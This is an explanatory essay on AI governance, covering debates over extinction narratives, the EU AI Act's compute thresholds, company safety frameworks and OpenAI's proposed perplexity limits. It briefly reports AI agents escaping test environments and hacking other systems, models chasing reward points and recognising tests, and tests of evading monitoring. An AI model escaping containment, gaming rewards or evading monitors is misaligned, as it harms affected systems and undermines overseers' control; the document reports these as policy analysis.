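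Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two sets of papers have become more alike over the years, mainly because AI safety papers have moved closer to AI ethics. They caution that this may only be because AI writing tools are making all papers sound the same. However, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations were still within one field or the other.

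### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

Researchers can test the claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 were from Britain and the rest were from the United States. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a catastrophic danger, another read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious each would be.

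The table shows the change in average ratings among people who read about catastrophe. The June experiment was the largest, with 4,800 people, and repeated questions from both earlier experiments.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment to ask | June experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* (February) | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* (February) | +0.12 |
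| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

*Statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

If the headlines had distracted people, the figures for immediate harm should be negative, but only one of the six is. In May, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop is not trivial, and it only just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. But it didn't recur in June, when there were more participants and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. The three experiments tested 69 hypotheses, so three or four results would probably have looked significant before correction even if the headlines had no effect. Whatever they had read, participants in June considered AI more capable of causing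 immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop thinking about present harm. It is much weaker evidence about the critics' main worry, which is about money and political time. A survey participant can rate every danger higher at once, but a foundation that gives a million dollars to one project can't give the same million to another, and a parliamentary committee has only so many days for hearings. Hoes and Gilardi studied members of the public, who don't control grants or hearings. Reading five headlines is also very different from living through years of news coverage.

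Müller and Spielkamp show that AI safety has rich and well-connected supporters. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with roots in effective altruism, has given $336 million to AI safety research. In 2022 one of its fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. But AI ethics lost out as a result only if some of this money and time would otherwise have gone to it, and the foundation might well have spent the $336 million on global health instead.

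Häggström explains that attention to AI safety could either reduce or increase attention to AI ethics. Suppose AI safety gets 30 units of attention and AI ethics gets 70. If the total is fixed and AI safety rises to 50, AI ethics must fall to 50. But if fear of extinction gets more people interested in AI's dangers generally, the total might rise to 150, which would leave 100 for AI ethics. Häggström cites two early studies that favour the second possibility. One found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after the open letters of 2023. In the other, people who had first learned about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics. He doesn't consider either conclusive, and the popularity of chatbots in 2023 could have increased interest in almost anything to do with AI.

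Britain's House of Lords said that fears that AI threatens human existence were exaggerated and must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024). The Lords committee also said that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks. This single case doesn't show how legislators elsewhere have divided their time between immediate problems and existential risks.

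Some critics think there is no need to choose between present and future risks, because work on present problems would also make extinction less likely. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued in July 2023 that a rogue AI would have to get past several natural checkpoints, and that people could strengthen these by dealing with today's challenges. That is plausible for a danger like hacking, which already exists in a milder form, but less so for one with no present counterpart. The article also said the main concern should be suffering that "existing and soon-to-exist technologies" could cause. So even these critics consider some future AI, and they disagree with AI safety researchers partly about how far ahead it is sensible to look.

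### Lazar's case for anticipation

Seth Lazar tries to answer that question in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He accepts a good deal of the criticism. Much of the theory of existential risk is deterministic, he agrees, and earlier writers were wrong to think that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers. But he argues that people particularly need to anticipate harm when four conditions hold:

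1. The technology is progressing rapidly.
2. Little time may pass between a discovery and its use throughout society.
3. The possible outcomes range from very good to very bad.
4. People have some way to influence the outcome beforehand.

These conditions help explain why Nordmann could be right about immortality without being right about AI. Nobody was making rapid progress towards immortality, so it failed the first condition, which AI clearly meets. Whether AI meets the second is more doubtful, and Lazar concedes that there is more room to wait and see if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow diffusion. He thinks AI is unusual on the fourth condition. An ethicist can argue for or against human cloning but can't do much to change how cloning works, whereas developers can build some safeguards into an AI agent itself. Ethicists outside the companies still have to persuade developers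 to do so.

Lazar then replaces predictions with conditional claims. He asks what hazards and opportunities would arise under present institutions if AI gained abilities that plausibly extend those it has now. Agents might stay too unreliable for serious work, become as good with a computer as a competent person, or surpass people at everything. Researchers can study each of these futures without predicting which will happen. They look for features of the technology that would make some outcome more likely and for points where someone could intervene, which leaves room for human choice.

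This answers Nordmann's complaint about grammar, because the "if" never disappears, but it answers his complaint about scarce attention less fully. One could ask endless conditional questions, and choosing which to study first requires at least a rough idea of what is likely. Limiting the questions to those within the technological horizon, the range of futures people can reasonably understand today, excludes the wildest but still leaves a great many.

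Lazar also says that conditional claims can't plausibly contribute to hype. That seems too confident, since readers may forget the "if" even when the writer carefully includes it. He is just as quick to dismiss the complaint about attention, calling it "wrong on every level", but then says that whether one cause takes attention from another is an empirical question. His second statement is the better answer, given how little anyone has measured this.

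### Is transformative AI too far away to think about?

Agents are an easy case, because they already exist in a basic form. To decide whether transformative AI is also within the horizon, Lazar proposes two tests:

- Will it come from systems relevantly similar to today's?
- Will the rest of the world look more or less as it does now when it arrives?

Lazar thinks ethical work on transformative AI is feasible and urgent if the answer to both questions is yes, and neither if both answers are no. He answers yes to both, while granting that reasonable experts disagree. He sees a real chance of transformative AI within a decade, and expects its design to resemble present models at least as much as the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 resembles the much older GPT-2. Today's leading companies would probably build it, so people can already try to influence how they do so.

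Both answers depend heavily on timing. Most laws, companies and governments will still be recognisable if transformative AI arrives in five years, but they may not be if it takes forty, and detailed plans from the 2020s could then be useless. Under Lazar's tests, people who expect rapid transformation therefore have a much stronger reason to plan for transformative AI than people who expect AI to remain a normal technology for decades. But recursive self-improvement could weaken the first answer even on a short timetable, because after several rounds of AI designing its own successors, the newest models might have little in common with present ones.

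Lazar's most cautious proposal for this work is to take a company's own goal and ask what it leaves out. For example, if a company says it will build a safe superintelligence, people can ask it now how citizens would keep democratic control of the system. The system could do exactly what its makers intended and still leave voters with nothing important to decide. The company's answer matters even if superintelligence never arrives. This question is very close to Nordmann's question about why anyone should accept the promise.

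### When a successful warning looks like a false alarm

Lazar's main evidence that anticipation works is algorithmic discrimination. It is now common knowledge that careless use of machine learning can disadvantage minorities, but he thinks it has done less damage than a reader of the research might have feared. He credits researchers who demonstrated the bias, suggested remedies and argued against using systems that nobody could fix. His examples are Google's racist labelling of photographs, early search results for the phrase "black girls", and face recognition that was less accurate for some groups. In each case, he says, people identified the problem early and the systems improved as a result.

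This may well be right, but Lazar gives no figures for the harm that occurred or would have occurred without the warnings, and he accepts that its size is debatable. It may also be too soon to judge, because companies are still adopting AI for hiring and lending, as a member of the Delphi panel pointed out.

The example also doesn't quite support the conclusion Lazar draws from it. All three systems already existed when researchers found the faults. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, whose 2018 study he cites, tested commercial products. Someone who insisted on judging only observable systems could have issued the same warnings. The researchers did look ahead in that they acted before biased systems had spread as widely as they might have. That is a good argument for anticipating the spread of present AI, but only indirect support for anticipating abilities that no system has yet. Gebru evidently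 distinguishes between the two, since she is among the best-known critics of AI safety.

Even so, the case illustrates a general problem with judging warnings by what happens next. If people heed a warning and prevent the harm, it can look as though there was never any danger. Suppose a danger is as likely to be real as imaginary. If it is real, it causes harm 90% of the time when nobody acts and 20% of the time when people take precautions. If it is imaginary, it never causes harm. Now suppose that no harm occurs.

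| What people did | Chance beforehand that the danger was real | Chance after no harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0.05 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 9% |
| Took precautions | 50% | 0.40 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 44% |

The absence of harm is strong evidence of a false alarm if nobody tried to prevent the harm, but hardly any evidence if people took effective precautions.

Any forecaster whose predicted disaster didn't happen can use the same reasoning. Showing that a warning worked also requires evidence that someone acted on it and a reason to think the action prevented the harm, ideally a comparison with places that ignored the warning. The predicted flood of election deepfakes does poorly by this standard, because Narayanan and Kapoor found that propagandists already had cheap ways to deceive people without AI. Face recognition does better, since researchers can compare a product's error rates before and after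 its maker responded. The link between warning and response is unusually clear for HAWK, since anyone with the necessary mathematics can follow the attack and see why the designers withdrew HAWK.

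## How can law be written for a technology that keeps changing?

HAWK was easy to withdraw only because nobody depended on it yet. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, other systems depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma.

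Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the dilemma. He advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could notice early and correct easily. The dilemma keeps returning with AI because companies and schools already depend on existing models while new ones arrive with abilities nobody has studied. A legislator who takes the static view sees only a mature technology with known effects, and writes rules to fit it.

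*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) discusses a recent version of this problem, which the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench weak or badly aimed rules if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait. Xavier wants rules that would work whether AI progress slows, continues at its present rate or accelerates. Legislators have several ways to attempt this, and the European Union's AI Act uses most of them.

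### From uses to models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities. For high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, it required companies to manage risks, keep records and let people oversee the system. It placed few or no requirements on most other systems.

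This approach seemed suited to a changing technology, since a use such as hiring remains the same whatever software a company adopts, but it assumed that each system had an intended use. The model behind ChatGPT can rank job applicants, write software or explain chemistry, even if its developer had none of these uses in mind. European governments were already discussing general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but negotiators worked out separate rules for general-purpose models during 2023. The Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after it was proposed.

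The strictest of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Their developers have to test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Researchers often estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

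Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues list other criteria it may use, including test results, the size of the training data and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that the numerical criteria don't cover. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months.

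Legislators could have chosen a different measure, but the measures closest to actual harm become available latest.

| Measure | When it is known | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Before training | Developers know in advance which rules will apply | It is a poor guide to risk |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Outsiders may be able to repeat them | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
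| Number of users | After release | It reflects the model's reach in society | Developers of freely downloadable models may not know it |

Bommasani and colleagues advise against using company size to decide whom a rule covers, because a small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did. They also warn against letting companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them. An earlier AI law in New York did this, and few companies concluded that they had to comply.

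### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold may come to cover unremarkable models as companies buy more chips, and to miss powerful ones as training methods improve. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. Developers could build an equally good model with 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations after one year, 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three, which is below the EU's threshold.

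This is already a practical problem. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer, according to a Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, set its threshold at 10²⁶ and would not have covered most of them. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses the same number but also counts computation for later fine-tuning. The EU's threshold is lower and may still cover many of these models.

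Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer during use, and changing the number can't fix this other weakness. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning and 2 × 10¹⁶ to write 100,000. The longer attempt may solve a problem that the shorter one doesn't, but a law based on training compute alone treats both as equally risky because the training total is the same.

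Bommasani and colleagues conclude that training computation should serve at most as an easy first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. They also recommend that legislators let regulators replace the measure as well as adjust its threshold. The AI Act partly does this through its alternative criteria. But this flexibility helps only if officials notice that the technology has changed and are willing to act, and companies have strong reasons to lobby against a stricter measure.

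### Late duties and unreleased models

The Act's original high-risk rules have had a different problem. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have safety rules (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review).

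Punishing companies for breaking rules that nobody has fully explained makes little sense, but job applicants will have waited more than six and a half years from the proposal for protection against a harm that researchers had documented before 2021. The same amendment's ban on apps that create fake nude images of people applied after only about four months. Legislators can act quickly on a narrow harm that everyone can recognise, but broad duties to manage risk take longer because companies need to know what counts as managing it.

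A more basic question is when the law begins to apply. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, but some lawyers argue that the exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that formal investigations could begin that month.

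The text gives each side some support. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's computers is certainly acting in the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial to collect data, which fits an accident poorly. One of the Act's introductory recitals also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but recitals help courts interpret a law and don't create duties.

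A law that applies only once a model is released fits the normal technology view well enough, but on the rapid transformation view it could miss a company's use of an unreleased model to develop the next one. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic had three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model was markedly stronger than anything the company had released.

### Duties that don't mention AI

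Legislators can avoid outdated definitions by leaving the technology out of the law. A ban on discrimination in hiring applies whether an employer uses a manager, a spreadsheet or an AI agent to screen applicants, so it doesn't have to be updated for each new model. Bommasani and colleagues think regulators could deal with many AI harms under their existing powers. They propose requiring developers to report incidents and letting users do so voluntarily, which would show where those powers fall short.

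The disadvantage of general duties is that they are mostly enforced after the harm is done. A rejected job applicant has to suspect discrimination and then prove it, usually without seeing how the software ranked anyone. The employer may blame the company that sold the software, which may blame the developer of the model. Courts can eventually decide who is liable and compensate the victim, but compensation is no help after an irreversible disaster. A neutral law can also contain a hidden static assumption. For example, a requirement to prove intent presupposes that a person made the decision.

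### Rules with a date on them

Lawmakers can also accept that a rule will go out of date and decide in advance when to review it. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses need changing. Xavier recommends that public bodies review their AI arrangements every three or six months, including incidents, near misses and any change in how much AI does unsupervised.

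Even frequent reviews may be too slow. Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, note that four leading companies released major models within 25 days in late 2025. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year. Frequent reviews also take up the time of the few officials who understand the subject, and a review doesn't oblige anyone to change the rule.

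An expiry clause is stronger because the rule lapses unless legislators renew it. This addresses the later half of Collingridge's dilemma, when a bad rule has gained defenders and is hard to remove. But legislators may renew rules out of habit. In 2001 the US Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. It would be worse for AI safety if a useful protection lapsed because a divided parliament missed the deadline. Expiry clauses therefore suit experimental or burdensome rules better than basic safeguards.

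### What kind of change should trigger a rule?

Rules can also depend on events instead of dates. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages at which a government might act. First, a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then companies deploy it in widely used products. Finally, it measurably affects society, for example by changing productivity or employment. Different policies should respond to different stages.

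They argue that safety and security rules should respond to capability, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. Labour policy can usually wait for evidence of lost jobs or falling wages, but governments would still have to prepare unemployment insurance and retraining programmes beforehand, since these take years to set up. Support for research shouldn't wait for any trigger. The AI Act's high-risk rules belong mainly to the middle stage, because they apply when a company sells or uses AI for a particular purpose.

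This partly resolves the disagreement between the two dynamic views. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that harm depends on deployment is convincing for hiring software, but less so for a model that someone could steal or that could escape from a test. Sarma and colleagues do accept Narayanan and Kapoor's point that a capability matters only if it changes the real situation, for example by giving attackers an advantage over defenders.

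There is less agreement about whether triggers should be automatic. Xavier proposes "if-then" rules, under which a certain capability or pattern of incidents would immediately lead to tighter access, independent review or suspension. Sarma and colleagues are wary of such triggers because AI has already passed several remarkable milestones, and no single one changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to define in advance, and people then argue about whether a model has crossed them. In war games held in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

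Whether a legal response should be automatic probably depends on what the response is. Officials can easily reverse a temporary limit on who may use a model, so a false alarm does little harm and the limit can reasonably be automatic. Shutting down a company's research because of one disputed test is much harder to justify. Both responses also need someone able to carry them out. The World Internet Conference recommends setting capability thresholds in advance for harms that may be irreversible, and keeping the ability to shut a system down. But when it assessed 24 countries, it found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment or for reporting incidents.

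### When companies write the triggers

Most existing capability triggers are in AI companies' own safety frameworks. A company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it and promises stronger protections if the model has it. This can work quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities, whereas no legislature could have tested the model and written a rule within days.

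The company can also rewrite the promise. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should be required to do. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", since Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic does promise regular risk reports and a chance for senior figures and the board to veto major advances. The critic Nathan Calvin objects that the new version dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if Anthropic couldn't show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts how Dario Amodei replied with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos and supporting SB 53. These sacrifices are evidence of good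 faith, but they don't replace a promise that outsiders could hold the company to.

A vague threshold gives the company even more discretion. When Anthropic tested how much Claude Mythos 5.2 could help with biology, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees that the model hadn't crossed the higher biology threshold, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what result would have crossed it.

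He disputes Anthropic's decision that the model hadn't crossed a threshold for speeding up AI research, because METR had just published its estimate of how much the company's progress had sped up. That estimate was for a later internal model, so it doesn't prove him right, but he thinks the two models are close in ability. Anthropic also made the decision itself, and it would have borne the burden of a different answer.

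### A limit measured by perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a trigger that all the leading companies would share. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the technical case on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) says the limits would move as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The main difficulty with promises that a company makes alone is that caution can leave it behind its rivals, which shared limits would prevent.

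Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. After each token, the model gives a probability to every possible next one. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually followed:

log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability given to the actual next token)

A lower score is better, and a model that always gave the actual token a 50% chance would score 0.69. The scores below are OpenAI's, and the probabilities follow from them if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

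| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the actual token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 and fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 and useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | A run of major results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that he can't predict |

Pachocki argues that pretraining, the first stage of training, creates a model's unexpected abilities, and that later training mostly draws them out. A limit on perplexity could therefore apply before anyone knew which new abilities to fear. It would also reflect improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. He proposes that companies agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

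On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity was a poor basis for a limit, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese summary, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

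| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from reasoning, and Kaplan's figures show how large those gains can be. Scores rose 10 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 alongside better pretraining, while o3 gained 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no improvement in pretraining. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* adds that the perplexity of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so a regulator watching only perplexity would have concluded that little was happening.

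Kaplan also worries that, to stay within the limit, companies might manipulate the score or rely more on reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase points or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining have shown less misaligned behaviour, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that these scores are harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. But if the pattern is real, a limit on pretraining alone could make AI less safe.

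Anthropic has an interest in this argument, because its unreleased November model had a much lower perplexity than its predecessors and a strict limit might soon affect it. But the objection about reinforcement learning rests largely on OpenAI's models, so it doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic.

Comparing different companies' models would be difficult too. Suppose two models predict text equally well, but one splits it into four-character tokens and the other into five-character tokens. If the first scores 0.76 per token, the second will score 0.95, which would make it look like a model from the GPT-3.5 era. Measuring per character would remove this difference, but companies would still need to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Pachocki's figures come from OpenAI's private code, so outsiders can't check them.

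Some text is unpredictable even in principle, which sets a floor on the score, and nobody knows where that floor is either. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable error if the floor were 0.50, but more than half if it were 0.65. Limits that look evenly spaced could therefore allow very different increases in ability.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also suggests placing outside auditors inside companies and waiting a while before using a new model to develop its successor. This approach would be harder to game than a single number and would apply before release, when the AI Act may not. It would also give companies more to argue about, since the measures could give conflicting results. Perplexity could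 still be one of the measures, because researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength before the later stages of training.

Neither company has settled who would enforce a limit. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Pachocki didn't specify the safety milestone or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date. He thinks AI could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. If governments and companies took as long to agree on a first limit as the EU took over the AI Act, the limit would come into force in early 2030.

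## Which policies does each view favour, and which make sense on both?

Each view of AI leads fairly naturally to its own set of policies, although people can support those policies without holding the view. For example, a shared limit on AI's abilities would take years to negotiate, and the effort makes most sense if AI is about to become far more powerful. People who don't expect that would rather put their political effort into other policies.

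### Three programmes

On the static view, governments mainly need to enforce the laws they have. If AI's abilities and faults will stay much the same, officials already know what to prevent, and laws against discrimination, fraud and unsafe products cover a good deal of it. Officials lack investigators and evidence more than legal powers. An employment regulator could, for example, send identical applications under different names through popular hiring software and act against employers whose software treats the applications differently. People who expect AI to change can support all of this, but they would not consider it enough.

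That difference affects how much is at stake when a national law overrides state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a draft bill that would, for three years, block state laws on how companies build AI models. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would leave in place state rules on how people use AI, as well as general privacy, consumer protection and civil rights law. On the static view, little is lost, since the laws that protect people from today's systems remain in force. On the rapid transformation view, those three years may be the most important ones, so the quality of the federal rules that replace the state ones matters a great deal.

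The normal technology view favours resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. In the view's founding essay, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience the main defence against catastrophe and treat reducing uncertainty about AI as a policy goal in its own right. They also want governments to help people adopt AI. A hospital that uses AI to find weaknesses in its own computers, for example, becomes harder to attack.

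In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose spending $80 million a year on an early-warning system for disease, which would look for unfamiliar genetic sequences in samples from travellers, waste water and clinics. They also suggest using AI to translate hundreds of millions of lines of insecure public code into Rust, a programming language that rules out whole classes of error, and finishing the most important code before 2030. These resilience projects would be useful even against ordinary epidemics and ordinary criminals.

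On the rapid transformation view, recovering afterwards may not be possible. Someone who expects a self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years, as the AI Futures Project does, therefore has reason to want limits on development, release or access in place before it starts. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two relevant bills. One, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would set up a framework for testing the most advanced models before deployment. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to be able to shut down the most powerful systems. Some members of Congress would go further and ban superintelligence, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

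Many people who build AI want at least the option of slowing down. About 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (reprinted in full in Clark's *Import AI 467*). They complained that no company or country can risk slowing down alone and that nobody yet has the tools to do it together, but they didn't ask for a slowdown now.

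### Thompson's case for extraordinary action

Derek Thompson accepts the normal technology view of jobs but not its view of danger. In his May 2026 essay, he argues that AI is abnormal because it can have abilities its developers did not foresee. A language model trained to predict text can turn out to be good at hacking, and its developers may not know this until they test it. He contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but never turned into fighter jets or coronaviruses. Thompson thinks governments may therefore have to stop companies from selling AI products that are too dangerous.

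Later that month Kapoor and Narayanan replied for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson hadn't said exactly which restrictions he wanted, so they offered their own account of what makes an intervention extraordinary:

1. It is precautionary, restricting people because of harm that officials expect but nobody has yet demonstrated.
2. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
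3. It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

An intervention can have one or two of these marks without the others, and the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. This test is useful partly because it shows how to make a restriction less extraordinary. For example, a law on releasing dangerous models wouldn't have the third mark if Congress debated and passed it. The first mark is harder to avoid, because any attempt to prevent an irreversible disaster has to come before the disaster. A rule that demands more evidence for precautions will therefore be hardest to satisfy where precautions matter most.

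Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of how difficult it is to stop a technology from spreading is nuclear weapons. The effort has taken a treaty, an international inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It has partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and hide. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck. The basic methods are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would have to control which models companies publish, then who can use them over the internet, and eventually perhaps what researchers may write or where they may work.

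They also recall earlier restrictions that look foolish now. The US government once limited exports of encryption software, asked for a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Courts and officials later lifted these limits, and encryption made online banking possible. The comparison favours their side, because the feared damage was fairly modest and the benefits turned out to be huge. They give one contrary example, in which the public accepted a large expansion of government surveillance after bombers began using dynamite.

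### Which of these arguments depend on speed?

The claim about bottlenecks depends less on speed than on what a government is trying to control. Training a leading model has a physical bottleneck because it takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, and few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. Fist and colleagues estimate that export controls have left US companies with about ten times as much AI computing power as Chinese ones, and that the American lead is about eight months. They think stricter controls on chips, together with measures against copying and theft, could extend it to more than two years. Copying a finished model has no such physical bottleneck, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, nobody can recall them.

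Kapoor and Narayanan regard chip controls as a modest intervention and think the gap between the best models and freely available ones is a few months at most. The value of such a gap depends on how fast AI improves. Fist and colleagues estimate that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. An eight-month gap is 1.6 doublings, so the best restricted models would be about three times as capable at hacking as those anyone could download. If AI stopped improving, defenders would get a single eight-month period to prepare. If AI keeps improving, they get a new head start with each generation of models, but each time they have to prepare for a worse threat.

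Rapid progress also makes resilience harder to achieve in time. In summer 2026, Fist and colleagues expected Chinese organisations to have models as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year, which left the United States about four months to prepare. That is enough time to fix some widely used software, but a hospital that needs a year to replace its old equipment won't be ready.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that resilience, their own programme, needs legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act, and that the US government is bad at all this. Restricting a handful of companies looks attractive by comparison because a president can do it alone. They recommend making government work better, and there is time for that if AI's effects arrive over decades, but there may not be if they arrive within years. They answer that restrictions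 can also fail suddenly, since one discovery that made training much cheaper would put dangerous models within reach of people nobody had prepared for.

The warning about escalating government power is stronger if AI advances quickly. One set of restrictions might last for years if abilities grow slowly, but officials will keep finding reasons to extend them if growth is fast. At any speed, though, an official might use these powers to punish a company or favour its rival.

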